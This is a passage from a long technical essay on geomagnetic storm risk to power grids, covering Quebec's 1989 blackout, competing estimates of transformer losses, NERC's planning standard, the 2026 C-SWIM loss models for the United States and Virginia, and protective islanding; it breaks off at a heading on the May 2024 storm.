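Hydro-Québec said in a statement of 15 March 1989, reprinted in the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *Power Failure in Canada During 1989*, that the delay occurred because the blackout had made some essential equipment unavailable, especially on the lines from James Bay. This probably mattered a great deal, because the damaged equipment included the kind that operators need to control the voltage on long, lightly loaded lines. To make up the shortfall, Hydro-Québec bought power from Ontario, New Brunswick and two private systems, and redirected output from stations that normally served export customers.

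By noon the generating and transmission system was back, but 17% of customers still had no power. If they were typical households, that was about a million people. Several local networks had failed under the load. Electric heaters normally switch on and off at different times, but after hours without power in a Quebec March, nearly all of them run at once. Monday-morning demand added to the load. Kirkham and colleagues report that only 3,500 customers were still without power at 11:00, but Hydro-Québec's own statement, made two days after the event, is probably more reliable.

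Almost every step of a restart needs communications and staff:

- Operators need readings from substations to know which lines and breakers are usable.
- They need to talk to power stations and neighbouring utilities while they match generation to load.
- Crews have to inspect damaged equipment and repair local networks, and dispatchers have to reach them by radio or telephone.

A storm can interfere with these links while the grid is down. Barnes and colleagues list fading microwave signals and lost readings from remote equipment among the problems that utilities reported on 13 March. In Minnesota, radio traffic from the California Highway Patrol overpowered local transmissions.

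Quebec's next major blackout, in January 1998, took much longer to fix. An ice storm brought down 30,000 wooden poles in Canada and the north-eastern United States, and Quebec took four weeks to restore its power. *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (National Academies, 2017) reports that disrupted telephone, mobile and fibre-optic lines made communication difficult. The utilities' own microwave and mobile radio systems proved the most reliable. These systems are useful backups in a blackout, but the 1989 storm showed that geomagnetic storms can disrupt them too.

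### What it cost

The cost of the blackout depends on whether customers' losses are included. Customers lose working time, production and heating in a blackout, which usually costs far more than the utility's lost sales and repairs.

The restoration figures allow a rough estimate of the second kind of loss. If supply returned steadily between the reported times, Quebec lost the equivalent of 5.3 hours of full load in the first nine hours. Hydro-Québec lost 19,400 MW of load in the province, so it failed to deliver about 100 GWh. At an assumed loss of $5,000 per undelivered megawatt-hour, customers lost about $500 million, and at $10,000, about $1 billion. The actual loss may have been lower because the blackout began at night, when there was less business to interrupt, or higher because customers lost heat in winter.

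For comparison, Barnes and colleagues cite a cost of $1 billion for a four-hour blackout in France, and more than several billion for a possible one in the north-eastern United States. These figures are from around 1990 and are not adjusted for inflation.

### What Hydro-Québec changed

The quickest change was to raise the limits on the compensators' relays. Barnes and colleagues give the settings as multiples of each relay's reference current.

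| Protection | Limit in March 1989 | New limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compensator transformer, excess current | 1.4 for 0.65 s | 2.0 for 0.65 s |
| Switched capacitors, excess current | 1.5 for 0.65 s | 2.0 for 0.65 s |
| Switched capacitors, overload | 1.08, and 1.3 for 5 s | 1.83 for 10 s |

Hydro-Québec also disconnected one type of overvoltage protection at Chibougamau and La Vérendrye. Barnes and colleagues warn that the higher limits may age the equipment faster. During a storm alert, the utility now blocks the compensators from tripping, so the relays only sound an alarm. It has increased the number of compensators from seven to eleven.

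By 1996 the utility had put series capacitors into several of its 735 kV lines. These sit in the path of the current and cancel part of a line's reactance, so the line can carry more power with less risk of instability. They also block GIC, because direct current cannot pass through a capacitor. Hydro-Québec had planned them before the blackout to improve stability, and protection against storms was an added benefit.

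Instruments at eight substations now directly measure how badly a storm is distorting the supply by comparing the positive and negative peaks of the voltage 60 times a second. Saturated transformers make the peaks unequal, and an alarm goes off when the difference exceeds 2.2 to 3.0%, depending on the substation. During a severe storm, operators cut the maximum flow on major lines by 10%, connect as many lines as possible, keep more generators in reserve and stop any tests. The alarm gives no advance notice, so the utility also subscribes to a forecasting service.

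In the early 2000s, Béland and Small concluded that the main network could operate correctly during any realistic geomagnetic storm. The engineering case for this is good, but the evidence from real storms is thin. The difference between the voltage peaks had exceeded 10% before the changes and seemed lower in major storms between 1998 and 2001, though Béland and Small found it hard to draw a firm conclusion. No storm since March 1989 has matched that month's storm on the Dst index.

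The new relay settings address the false trips of 1989, but they can't prevent a collapse caused by reactive demand alone. To prevent that, Quebec depends on its series capacitors, extra compensators and the 10% margin on its lines. No storm as large as the one in 1989 has yet tested these defenses together.

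## How many transformers would a superstorm destroy?

Quebec had most of its power back within nine hours in 1989 because the storm left nearly all its large transformers intact. A storm that ruined hundreds of them could leave some regions short of power for years, since manufacturers build each one to order. John Kappenman, an engineer who modelled storms for US government agencies, warned of losses on that scale. NERC expects a severe storm to cause a blackout but to destroy few transformers. Most of the evidence supports NERC's view. The main uncertainty is whether old transformers would fail at currents that newer ones tolerate.

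### The case for more than 300

Kappenman did the work at Metatech, a consulting firm, for a federal commission on electromagnetic pulse attacks and for the Federal Emergency Management Agency. He presented the results at a 2008 workshop, which the National Academies' *Future Solutions, Vulnerabilities, and Risks* summarises. *Geomagnetic Storms and Their Impacts on the U.S. Power Grid* (Kappenman, 2010) gives a fuller account.

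In Kappenman's scenario, the magnetic field at the ground changes by 4,800 nT per minute in a storm centred on 50 degrees of geomagnetic latitude, about the same as New York's. Quebec's grid collapsed at about 480 nT per minute. Kappenman chose the higher figure because instruments had recorded more than 2,000 nT per minute at comparable latitudes in 1972, 1982 and 1989, and anecdotal evidence suggested that older storms had reached nearly 5,000.

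Kappenman's model turns this change into an electric field, using nine profiles of the ground for different regions, and then into a GIC for every transformer at 345 kV and above. He counted a transformer as at risk if it would carry at least 90 A per phase. The results were:

- about 365 large transformers at risk of failure or permanent damage
- a possible grid collapse across regions that are home to more than 130 million people
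- a cost of $1 trillion to $2 trillion in the first year
- a full recovery in 4 to 10 years, depending on the damage

The 90 A threshold is a judgement, and Kappenman considered it conservative. At 30 A, roughly what he thought the design at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey could withstand, the count about doubles. Many of the transformers at risk are step-up transformers, which connect power stations to the grid. In the north-eastern United States, the 90 A threshold puts 94 of them at risk, which connect about 15% of the region's generating capacity. At 30 A, the share rises to about 30%.

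The 130 million people in the famous estimate live where Kappenman thought the grid could collapse, which can happen without damaging any equipment. The long recovery depends on transformer losses, and the share of transformer capacity at risk ranged from 1% to 97% across states. Later summaries often combined the population figure with the long recovery, as if 130 million people would be without power for years. Kappenman was more confident about the collapse than about the permanent damage.

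### Why other reviewers doubted it

The US Department of Homeland Security asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, whether the scenario was plausible. In *Impacts of Severe Space Weather on the Electric Grid* (2011), JASON was "not convinced". Kappenman had kept some of his algorithms proprietary, so the group could not check them and thought the analysis unsuitable for deciding national policy. It also warned that severe damage was possible and that nobody had done a rigorous risk assessment. *Protecting the Electric Grid from Geomagnetic Disturbances* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, still found it unclear how severe the risk was.

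The size of the assumed storm is probably the weakest part of the scenario. Kappenman assumed the magnetic field would change ten times as fast as in March 1989, and most GICs in his model grow nearly in proportion. The largest rises from under 200 A per phase to about 1,800 A. But Love and colleagues mapped a Carrington-scale storm and found electric fields on average only about 55% stronger than in 1989. Even if their extrapolation is too low, it is far below a tenfold increase.

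A NERC task force answered Kappenman directly in 2012. It judged voltage instability "far more likely" than the loss of many transformers, though it expected that some old designs and some units near the end of their lives could suffer damage. Its case rests largely on how quickly metal heats up. When a steady GIC begins, the temperature of a hot spot rises roughly as

rise after t minutes = final rise × (1 − exp(−t/τ))

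where τ is the time constant, about five minutes for a steel plate in one transformer that the task force examined. A two-minute pulse therefore produces only 1 − exp(−2/5), or 33%, of the rise that the same current would eventually cause. A large enough pulse can still do harm in that time.

The task force applied this reasoning to two real transformers, using a 100-year storm with a peak field of 5 V/km. The steel plate warmed by 8°C in the first and by 48°C in the second. At full load, the second would have reached at most 120°C, below the 200°C limit that the task force took from an engineering standard. With a field of 20 V/km, the task force's 100-year case for poorly conducting ground, the second transformer stayed above 200°C for 14 minutes, while the first reached 130°C.

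These results show that the two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. NERC's engineers agreed that a strong enough field would overheat some transformers. They disagreed with Kappenman mainly about how strong and widespread the field would be, and about how many transformers resemble the weaker of the two.

Both sides cited an experiment in which Hydro-Québec fed direct current into 735 kV transformers, in steps of up to 75 A that lasted an hour each. Kappenman pointed to the sharp rise in temperature within three minutes of the step to 75 A. NERC emphasized that the hottest part ended up 52°C above the surrounding oil, and that the oil showed no notable rise in the gases that overheating produces. In Finland, the grid operator Fingrid raised the neutral current in two 400 MVA transformers to 200 A in steps of 10 to 15 minutes, without damage.

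These tests show that good designs can cope with large currents, but provide little evidence about bad ones. JASON cites a simulation of a different design in which one part reached 500°C after 30 minutes at 100 A per phase.

Kirkham and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory simulated the western grid of the United States and Canada without the transformers at the ends of lines that were longer than 150 miles (about 240 km) and had no series capacitors. The grid was not substantially at risk, because it has few such lines. But shorter lines can also carry large currents, as the example network in NERC's guide shows.

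### Salem, South Africa and Malmö

The best-documented American loss is the step-up transformer at the Salem plant, made up of three single-phase units. During the storm of March 1989, it drew more reactive power and became very noisy. Inspectors later found charred connections between sections of the low-voltage windings in two of the units. The third was clean, although GIC normally divides about equally among the phases.

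Kappenman estimated that the GIC at Salem peaked at about 90 A per phase and stayed near the peak for less than two minutes. He took the damage as proof that short pulses can destroy a transformer. NERC traced the overheating to currents circulating in the connections, which were of an old design, and JASON called this a design defect. JASON added that PJM, whose grid includes Salem, lost about one transformer a year to catastrophic failure from all causes and attributed only the Salem failure to GIC.

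Both accounts can be true. The storm probably burnt the connections because the design was weak, so losses in a larger storm depend on how many similar transformers are still in service. A second transformer of the same design at Salem may have suffered minor damage in a weaker storm that September. By contrast, engineers found no internal damage when they opened one of Allegheny Power's transformers, although the company estimated that parts of its tank wall had reached 400°C in March 1989, hot enough to discolour the paint.

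The South African losses after the storms of October and November 2003 are harder to interpret. The magnetic field there changed by less than 100 nT per minute, a fiftieth of the rate in Kappenman's scenario, at latitudes that engineers had considered safe. Kappenman gives two counts of lost transformers, 14 and 15. JASON mentions reports of five destroyed and ten damaged. The insurance market Lloyd's of London counts 12 that Eskom, the national utility, had to take out of service.

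Many of the failures came long after the storms. NERC lists a transformer at the Lethabo power station that tripped on 17 November 2003 and one at Matimba that tripped on 23 November. Eskom took another out of service in January 2004 and two more in June, and a second Lethabo transformer tripped in November 2004.

The delay makes the cause difficult to establish, because large transformers also fail without storms. Gas levels in the oil rose after the storms began, which suggests GIC played a part. Inspectors found small areas of heat damage in the paper insulation. NERC suggests that in transformers with corrosive oil, local heating from GIC could form copper sulphide, which weakens the insulation until it breaks down. If so, the storms may have damaged transformers that the oil had already made vulnerable.

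Heyns, Lotz and Gaunt (2020), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Power Network Susceptibility to GICs*, argue that currents as low as 6 A can cause damage that accumulates over many storms. They analysed GIC measurements from five storms on the Tennessee Valley Authority's grid. A storm in September 2014 caused the highest peak, 24 A, but a June 2015 storm that peaked at 16 A caused the greatest sustained exposure. Counts that rely on peak currents could therefore miss transformers that fail months later. The Tennessee data show exposure, not damage, so the claim about damage depends mainly on earlier work, especially in southern Africa.

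The same series of storms caused a very different failure in Sweden, where about 50,000 customers in and around Malmö lost power for less than an hour on 30 October 2003. Harmonics had tripped a protective relay with the wrong setting, much as in Quebec.

Geomagnetic storms have caused no blackouts or major damage in Finland, despite measured GICs of 200 A. JASON credits sturdier transformers, routine testing and coils in the ground connections. The coils also reduce GIC. Finland's record is good evidence that a grid can survive large currents, but American utilities have favoured cheaper types of transformer.

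### Estimates in between

Lloyd's published a middle estimate in *Solar Storm Risk to the North American Electric Grid* (2013). Its researchers simulated a Carrington-level storm, calculated the GIC in each large transformer and tracked the temperature of its windings minute by minute. They then estimated whether enough transformers would survive to supply each county's population.

The researchers concluded that 20 to 40 million Americans were at risk of an extended outage, lasting from 16 days to one or two years. How long the outage lasts depends largely on whether spare transformers are available. The risk was highest between Washington and New York. The researchers left out voltage collapse, so their figures cover only people who would lose power because of damaged transformers.

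The cost estimate of $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion is less reliable. It is based on average costs of power interruptions and the assumption that losses grow in proportion to the length of the outage. But a long outage may cost less per day as businesses adapt, or much more if water, transport and food supplies fail.

According to Power Magazine, a Cambridge study of a Carrington-class storm also produced intermediate figures. In its more serious scenarios, the storm damages about a fifth of the country's largest transformers, and about 80 of them suffer major or fatal damage.

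The most recent attempt at a global estimate gives much lower numbers. *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms* (Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger, 2024) extrapolates 37 years of magnetic records from Fresno, California, to rarer storms and other places. It applies the resulting fields to a crowd-sourced map of power lines and compares hot-spot temperatures with limits that fall with age, from 180°C for newer transformers to 140°C for those over 40 years old. It counts an area as losing power for months or years if more than a third of its transformers overheat, on the assumption that spares could cover smaller losses.

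Rivers and colleagues estimated that a once-in-10,000-year storm would cause long-term power loss for about 7.4 million people in Europe and 4.1 million in North America. That is roughly 1% of each population, a small loss for so rare a storm. Reviewers objected that the method smooths out local differences in the ground, so regional results could be wrong by orders of magnitude. The researchers reported the objections and published the study unrevised because they could not afford further work. Smoothing probably hides the places with the strongest fields, where transformers are most likely to overheat. The study also leaves out voltage collapse.

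| Estimate | Assumed storm | Large transformers lost | People without power for weeks or longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kappenman | 4,800 nT per minute at 50 degrees | About 365 at risk | Not given separately from the 130 million at risk of a blackout |
| Cambridge study, in Power Magazine | Carrington-class | A few to about 80 | 15 million to 50 million |
| Lloyd's | Carrington-level | No total | 20 million to 40 million |
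| Rivers and colleagues | Once in 10,000 years | No total | 4.1 million in North America |
| NERC | Severe | Few, mostly old | No estimate; hours to days for a voltage collapse |

The location of transformer losses can matter more than their number. In the mildest Cambridge scenario, only a few transformers suffer significant damage, yet 15 million people lose power for up to six months.

### The planning standard

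In *Reliability Standards for Geomagnetic Disturbances* (2013), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC, which it oversees, to write rules for geomagnetic storms in two stages. The first stage covered operating procedures. The second led to a planning standard, TPL-007, which requires utilities to assess their grids against a benchmark storm at least once every 60 months.

The benchmark starts from NERC's 8 V/km field, which planners scale for latitude and rock. The latitude factor is

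α = 0.001 × exp(0.115 × L)

where L is the geomagnetic latitude in degrees. It halves about every six degrees towards the equator, with a floor of 0.1. At 49 degrees, about the latitude of northern Virginia, the exponent is 0.115 × 49 = 5.635, and α is 0.001 × 280, or about 0.28. Before any adjustment for rock, the field is 8 × 0.28, or about 2.2 V/km. That is roughly twice the field that reproduced the conditions of the 1989 blackout in Hydro-Québec's simulation.

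The 150 km line from the earlier example, with a loop resistance of 3 ohms, would carry about 112 A in this field, or 37 A per phase. That is about half the 75 A at which the standard requires a heating study, but above the 30 A that Kappenman gives as the limit for the Salem design. A utility could therefore comply with the standard without examining a transformer of the type that failed in 1989.

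The benchmark may understate the danger in several ways:

- **Latitude.** The formula reduces the field at 50 degrees to less than a third of its full strength. Kappenman placed the centre of his storm there. The right factor depends on how far south the electrojet moves in storms larger than any that modern instruments have recorded.
- **Local fields.** One rock factor for a whole region cannot capture differences like those within Virginia. In 2016 FERC told NERC not to rely solely on wide-area averages, and NERC added a supplemental test with a field of 12 V/km. At 49 degrees that comes to about 3.4 V/km.
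- **Duration.** Heyns and colleagues criticise the focus on peak currents, which leaves out slow damage.

The May 2024 storm gave NERC a chance to check some of this against measurements. In *May 2024 GMD Event Review Plan* (2024), its staff proposed comparing modelled and measured transformer temperatures and testing how well the benchmark represents a 100-year storm. Stradford (2024), a compliance consultant, expected the review to recommend changes to the benchmark. According to Olson (2026), NERC's staff have since completed their report, which draws on records of outages, relay errors and GIC.

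Independent researchers have also begun to test the scaling factors. *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025) relates the largest GIC at each site to the site's latitude and rock factors. Such comparisons can show whether the factors rank sites correctly. But the May 2024 storm was weaker than the 1989 storm, so data from it can't establish how strong a 100-year field would be.

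### Replacing what burns

Losing a few transformers in separate places rarely threatens the electricity supply, because operators can route power around them. If many fail together, the length of the outage depends on how many spares are available and how quickly factories can build replacements.

Waiting times are much longer than when Kappenman wrote. He put manufacturing and testing at up to 15 months for a typical large transformer, and Lloyd's gave a range of 5 to 16 months in 2013. In mid-2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks (about 2.5 years) for large power transformers and 144 weeks (about 2.8 years) for step-up transformers. Those waits are for normal orders, and a storm that damaged several countries at once would make them much longer. Kappenman calculated that the losses in his scenario would exceed the world's annual production of transformers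 of that class.

Delivery adds time. A large transformer can weigh more than 450 tonnes when full of oil, which is too heavy to fly in. Crews have to drain and partly dismantle it, ship it, and then move it on special railway cars or trailers. Authorities often ask for about six months' notice to approve a route, though they would presumably act faster in an emergency. Once the transformer arrives, a trained crew needs several days or longer to reassemble it, fill it with oil and test it.

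Spares can shorten the wait only if they fit. Transformers differ in voltage, size and internal connections, even among neighbouring utilities. In 2010, a national sharing programme had about 170 spare or working transformers, but no step-up transformers and none for 765 kV lines. Power stations often share one step-up spare among as many as six sites, which works when failures are independent. In 1994 the Chicago utility Commonwealth Edison lost four step-up transformers in a month and had to borrow from outside its system. Kappenman suspected that repeated small storms had contributed.

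Lloyd's warned that a storm weaker than the Carrington event might damage only 10 to 20 transformers and still cause a long outage if they served the cities of the Atlantic coast. Finding the vulnerable transformers would cost little compared with such an outage. An engineer from the manufacturer ABB told JASON that a detailed analysis might cost about $50,000 per transformer, which would come to $50 million for the 1,000 most vulnerable. Lloyd's estimated that fitting 1,000 transformers with devices that block GIC would cost $100 million, though JASON cautioned that the cheapest kind does not suit many transformers in American grids.

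## The 2026 loss models for the United States and Virginia

JASON could not check Kappenman's estimate because parts of the method were proprietary. In 2026, Edward Oughton and colleagues at George Mason University published a loss estimate built largely from public data. Their Coupled Space Weather Impact Model (C-SWIM) estimates which large transformers would overheat in a storm, who would lose power and what that would cost. They estimated that a once-in-250-years storm would cause losses of $1.81 billion a day in the United States and leave about 5.1 million people and 135,000 businesses without power.

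These figures include only transformers that fail from heat and leave out voltage collapse, which blacked out Quebec in 1989. They also depend on an untested assumption about how much current a transformer can survive, and the May 2024 storm suggests this assumption is too pessimistic.

### From past storms to a daily loss

The national study appeared in *AGU Advances*, and *Eos*, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, summarised it in September 2026. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid*, by Vedaang Verma and colleagues, applies most of the national method to Virginia and rebuilds the parts that depend on the layout of the grid.

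The calculation starts with magnetic records of 92 past storms from American and Canadian observatories. Because the observatories are far apart, the researchers find a pattern of overhead currents that would reproduce the readings and use it to estimate the magnetic field in between. Earlier surveys had measured how strongly the ground responds to a magnetic disturbance at 1,696 sites. Combining those measurements with the estimated magnetic field gives the geoelectric field at each site during each storm.

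To represent storms rarer than any in the record, Verma and colleagues fitted a lognormal curve to each storm's peak voltage along each power line, then extended the curve to return periods of up to 250 years. Each line therefore has its own 250-year voltage. Real lines do not all peak at the same moment, so a storm that brought every line to its 250-year voltage at once would be rarer than once in 250 years. The modelled storms are probably somewhat too severe for their stated return periods.

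The next step is to treat the grid as a direct-current circuit and solve for the GIC at every substation. The Virginia model covers 12 states and the District of Columbia because current flows across state borders, and it includes 2,624 substations and 4,586 lines at 230 kV and above. Utilities do not publish the type or number of transformers at each substation, so the researchers drew both at random 3,000 times and calculated the currents for each draw.

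A failure curve then turns each current into a probability that the transformers fail. If they do, everyone in the surrounding area loses power. The researchers assigned each place to its nearest substation, which is a rough guide to which substation actually supplies it.

The last step is input-output economics, which uses tables of what each industry buys from the others. Suppose every dollar of output requires 46 cents of purchases from other firms. A factory that stops making $100 of goods a day stops buying $46 of supplies. Its suppliers then cut their own purchases by 46% of $46, or about $21, and so on up the chain. The total loss is

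100 ÷ (1 − 0.46) ≈ $185

This one-industry example is far simpler than the real tables, but its proportions are about right. On average, losses passed between industries made up 46% of the total in the Virginia scenarios.

### One point on the failure curve

The failure curve has the largest influence on the results and the least evidence behind it. The probability that a transformer fails at a current I is

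P = Φ( ln(I/m) ÷ σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m is the current at which half of such transformers fail, and σ sets how gradually the risk rises. The midpoint m is

m = 75 × (1 − 0.4F) ÷ C

in amperes per phase. F rises from 0 for a new transformer towards 1 for a very old one, and C is a scaling factor that the researchers drew at random between 0.6 and 1. They drew σ between 0.25 and 0.5.

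For a new transformer with C = 1 and σ = 0.35, the midpoint is 75 A. At 50 A, ln(50/75) is −0.405, and dividing by 0.35 gives −1.16. The normal distribution puts 12% of its area below that value, so the transformer has a 12% chance of failing. Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a long way:

| Assumption changed | Midpoint (A per phase) | Chance of failure at 50 A |
| --- | --- | --- |
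| None | 75 | 12% |
| Steeper curve, σ = 0.25 | 75 | 5% |
| Gentler curve, σ = 0.5 | 75 | 21% |
| Lowest scaling factor, C = 0.6 | 125 | 0.4% |
| Very old transformer, F = 1 | 45 | 62% |

The 75 A figure comes from NERC's planning standard, which requires a heating study at that level. Nobody has shown that half of new transformers fail at that current, and Verma and colleagues state that it is not a measured failure threshold. They also did not calibrate the curve to Virginia's transformers.

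The few direct tests do not show whether the curve's midpoint should be 75 A or 125 A. Fingrid tested two sturdy Finnish transformers, and each carried 200 A in the neutral, or about 67 A per phase, without damage. With a midpoint of 75 A, the curve gives each a 37% chance of failing, so both would survive about 40% of the time. With a midpoint of 125 A, each has less than a 4% chance of failing.

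The curve also doesn't account for duration. It assigns the same risk to a two-minute pulse and an hour-long current that reach the same level, although the short pulse heats the metal far less. Because the model uses peak voltages, this omission probably inflates the number of failures. The model could also miss the slow damage from smaller currents that Heyns and colleagues describe.

### What the models estimate

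The losses below are per day, and no scenario has a modelled end date. The May 2024 row gives simulated losses for that month's storm.

| Storm | People without power | Businesses | Direct loss per day | Total loss per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 100-year | 3.5 million | 91,000 | Not given | $1.22 billion |
| United States, 250-year | 5.1 million | 135,000 | $980 million | $1.81 billion |
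| Virginia, 100-year | 339,000 | 7,500 | $78.1 million | $145.5 million |
| Virginia, 250-year | 535,000 | 12,000 | $123.8 million | $230.6 million |
| Virginia, May 2024 | 323,000 | 6,400 | $73.8 million | $137.8 million |

The direct national loss is about $190 a day for each person without power, close to what an average American produces in a day, so the model in effect counts the whole output of a blacked-out area as lost. This overstates the loss for firms with generators and for work that people can make up later, but it may understate the loss from a long blackout that also stops the water supply.

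The published range for the national total, $1.65 billion to $1.96 billion, is too narrow to cover the full uncertainty, because the failure curve changes so much with its assumptions.

Drafts of the national study gave other totals, which still circulate. An early draft used a fixed current limit instead of a failure curve and assumed that every transformer above the limit failed. Its headline losses of $6 billion to more than $10 billion a day came from a 1,000-year storm and a limit of 25 A per phase. With a 250-year storm and a limit of 75 A, its median loss was only $0.8 billion. A later draft used gradual failure curves and put the 250-year loss at about $2 billion a day, with 5.7 million people losing power. The final revision to $1.81 billion mostly reflects fewer people losing power, since the loss per person stayed between $350 and $360 a day.

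Kappenman's estimate of $1 trillion to $2 trillion covers a year, so it is not directly comparable with the daily figures. At $1.81 billion a day, a year in which none of the lost supply was restored would cost about $660 billion, just inside the range that Lloyd's gave. Operators would restore many areas much sooner by rerouting power and installing spares. C-SWIM does not model how fast they could do this, which matters as much as the daily loss.

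### The storm that tested the model

The simulation of May 2024 is the best available check on these numbers because that storm happened. Verma and colleagues estimated that it would put 323,000 Virginians at risk of losing power and cost the state $121 million to $153 million a day. The real storm caused no such outage in Virginia.

The failure curve is the most likely source of the error. The developers checked the model's GICs against readings from the Tennessee Valley Authority's grid during the same storm, but they did no such check on the failures. If the curve overstates losses in a storm that Virginia withstood, it probably also overstates them for the 250-year storm, though one storm is not enough to estimate by how much.

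Omitting voltage collapse, however, lowers C-SWIM's loss estimates. The model would count almost none of the six million people who lost power in Quebec in 1989. Power returns much faster after a collapse than when transformers must be replaced, so combining the two kinds of loss would also require a model of restoration. Eos reports that the developers want future work to cover cascading failures, and storms that coincide with a heatwave or hurricane.

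For these reasons the models are more useful for comparing places than for predicting total losses. An error in the failure curve that applies everywhere would change the totals a lot but leave much of the ranking of substations intact. The ranking still depends on unknown equipment. At the most exposed substation, in Dinwiddie County south of Richmond, the average current in a 100-year storm is 186 A per phase, but it exceeds 321 A in one draw out of 20. At the second-ranked substation, the average is 110 A, and the current exceeds 289 A in one draw out of 20.

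### Virginia's rock, lines and data centres

Virginia looks unusually exposed to geomagnetic storms. It has 2.6% of the country's population but would account for about 13% of the national loss in a 250-year storm. The comparison is rough because the state and national studies used different grid models.

Geology is part of the reason. Resistive Appalachian rock lies under much of western Virginia, while the coastal plain sediments in the east conduct well. In earlier work that Verma and colleagues cite, the US Geological Survey estimated the 100-year geoelectric field at sites across the north-eastern United States. The highest and lowest values were both in Virginia.

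The highest modelled failure probabilities are in central Virginia, especially around Richmond, where the field is strong and high-voltage lines converge. Large data centres nearby include Meta's campus in Henrico County, just outside Richmond. The northern Virginia cluster, widely regarded as the largest in the world, centres on Ashburn in Loudoun County, about 165 km north of Richmond. It is inland of the coastal plain, so the state's most conductive ground does not protect it.

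If the model has the pattern right, the northern cluster's distance from Richmond makes its transformers less likely to burn out. Distance offers little protection against voltage sags or bursts of harmonics, which travel through the network. A brief disturbance may also be enough to make data centres switch to backup power automatically, as many in northern Virginia have done.

The Virginia study does not count data centres separately. It divides the economy into ten broad sectors and distributes each one geographically using postal areas and land cover, which gives little information about a few very large buildings. A data centre's backup generators would also maintain some of its output while fuel lasted.

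### Cutting the power on purpose

Verma and colleagues also tested a defence called protective islanding, in which operators would disconnect a small group of substations from the grid for six hours during the storm and then reconnect them. Customers there would lose power, but the transformers would be cut off from the long lines that collect GIC. A six-hour outage would cost much less than waiting a year for a new transformer.

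The difficulty is that current blocked in one place flows elsewhere, so a badly chosen island can move the danger to its neighbours. The researchers wrote three computer procedures for choosing one:

- Island A has three substations, chosen because they matter to the network and the local economy. The procedure ignored where the current would go next. In 10 of 12 storm scenarios, islanding made the losses worse.
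- Island B has two substations. The procedure estimated how current would redistribute, using a general measure of how it spreads through a network. The island reduced losses in all nine artificial storms but increased them in all three historical ones, by a net $400 million for May 2024.
- Island C is a single substation, Iron Bridge. The procedure calculated the currents in the three historical storms, including their direction. This island came out ahead in all 12 scenarios.

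In the model, Island C avoids $9.69 million of losses a day in the May 2024 storm. Over the 365 days assumed for replacing a transformer, that comes to about $3.5 billion against a cost of $204,000, a ratio of about 17,300 to 1. For the March 2015 storm, the ratio is about 50 to 1.

The estimated cost of Island C, about $204,000, is suspiciously low. The island has four boundary lines, and the researchers assumed $25,000 to open or close each one, so opening and later closing all four costs $200,000. That leaves about $4,000 for cutting off everyone the substation serves for six hours. At that rate, the whole area would produce less than $6 million a year, roughly the output of 70 average Americans. Assigning each place to its nearest substation may have given Iron Bridge too small an area. An area that small has little output to save, so nearly all the benefit must come from lower currents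 at other substations.

A higher outage cost would not by itself reverse a benefit-to-cost ratio of thousands to one. The benefit is less certain because it depends on the failure curve and the year-long wait. The May 2024 storm did not actually destroy those transformers, so islanding would not have saved the modeled $3.5 billion. For the 2015 storm, the benefit would fall below the cost if customers got their power back within about a week.

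The 12 scenarios also contain only three patterns of voltage directions, because the nine artificial storms all copy the pattern from May 2024. The procedure used all three to choose Island C, so it is unknown whether the island would work in a storm with a different pattern.

The plan could fail because of timing even if operators islanded the right part of the network. The main phase of a storm typically lasts six hours, but storms can arrive in several waves. If operators had islanded part of Quebec's network when the first CME arrived in March 1989 and reconnected it six hours later, they would have done so 17 minutes before the collapse.

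Cutting lines can also weaken a grid that is already short of reactive power. The researchers did not simulate this effect, and note that operators would have to check power flows before using any island. New Zealand's grid operator took a less drastic approach during the May 2024 storm. It disconnected selected lines while trying to keep everyone supplied, and measurements and modelling indicated that the GIC fell.

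### Losses outside the blackout zone

Oughton had studied the economics of storms long before C-SWIM. Oughton (2017) argued that little transparent research supported the claim of $1 trillion to $2 trillion in losses, and set out to show how the direct and indirect costs add up. A similar team had already developed a solar-storm stress test for the insurance industry.

The 2017 study assumed four blackouts, covering between 8% and 66% of the US population, and traced their economic effects. It did not calculate which transformers would fail. American losses ranged from $6.2 billion to $41.5 billion a day. AGU's *Extreme space weather-induced electricity blackouts could cost U.S. more than $40 billion* describes the smallest case as a blackout along a band centred on 55 degrees of geomagnetic latitude, with a direct loss of $3.2 billion a day.

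That smallest blackout affects about five times as many people as the 250-year storm in C-SWIM, which affects roughly 1.5% of the population. Most of the fall in estimated losses since 2017 therefore comes from a smaller blackout. This is an improvement for heat damage, because C-SWIM calculates the affected area from the rock, the lines and the storm. The regional blackouts assumed in 2017 may still be the better guide to a voltage collapse.

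In the 2017 study, direct losses averaged about 49% of the worldwide total. The rest fell outside the blackout zone, on suppliers that lost orders and customers that lost inputs. Trade links with other countries added between $0.8 billion and $7 billion a day on top of losses within the United States.

Estimates of these spillovers vary widely. Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues (2014), as summarised by Verma and colleagues, assumed a storm like that of 1989, a 10% loss of electricity in the worst-hit areas and a year to replace transformers. They put the global cost at $2.4 trillion to $3.4 trillion, about half of it in countries outside the affected area, which makes the total about twice the cost inside it. Eastwood and colleagues (2018) modelled two bursts of magnetic activity over western Europe and found direct losses of €9.3 billion but global costs of €787 billion to €1,108 billion,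 around 100 times as much. The two ratios cannot both be typical, and they differ largely because the methods treat recovery and foreign trade differently.

C-SWIM's ratio of just under two is relatively cautious. Input-output tables assume that each industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, but firms can often find another supplier within days, which makes the real loss smaller than the tables suggest. The tables also value each input at its price, so they can understate the loss of a cheap input that is very hard to do without.

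For example, if a company in Ohio pays $1,000 a day for an AI service that handles its customer orders and runs only in Virginia, the tables record a link worth $1,000. If the service failed for a day, the company could lose far more than that, or almost nothing if its staff could take orders by telephone. The Virginia study uses national tables, so it cannot show where such indirect losses fall.

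## The storm of May 2024 and what warning time buys

The storm that reached Earth on 10 May 2024 was the strongest in more than two decades. It disrupted satellites and satellite navigation and drove the largest GICs ever measured in New Zealand, but no large grid failed. Forecasters had watched the CMEs leave the Sun, but grid operators couldn't know how severe the storm would be until shortly before it began.

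### A large storm and few failures

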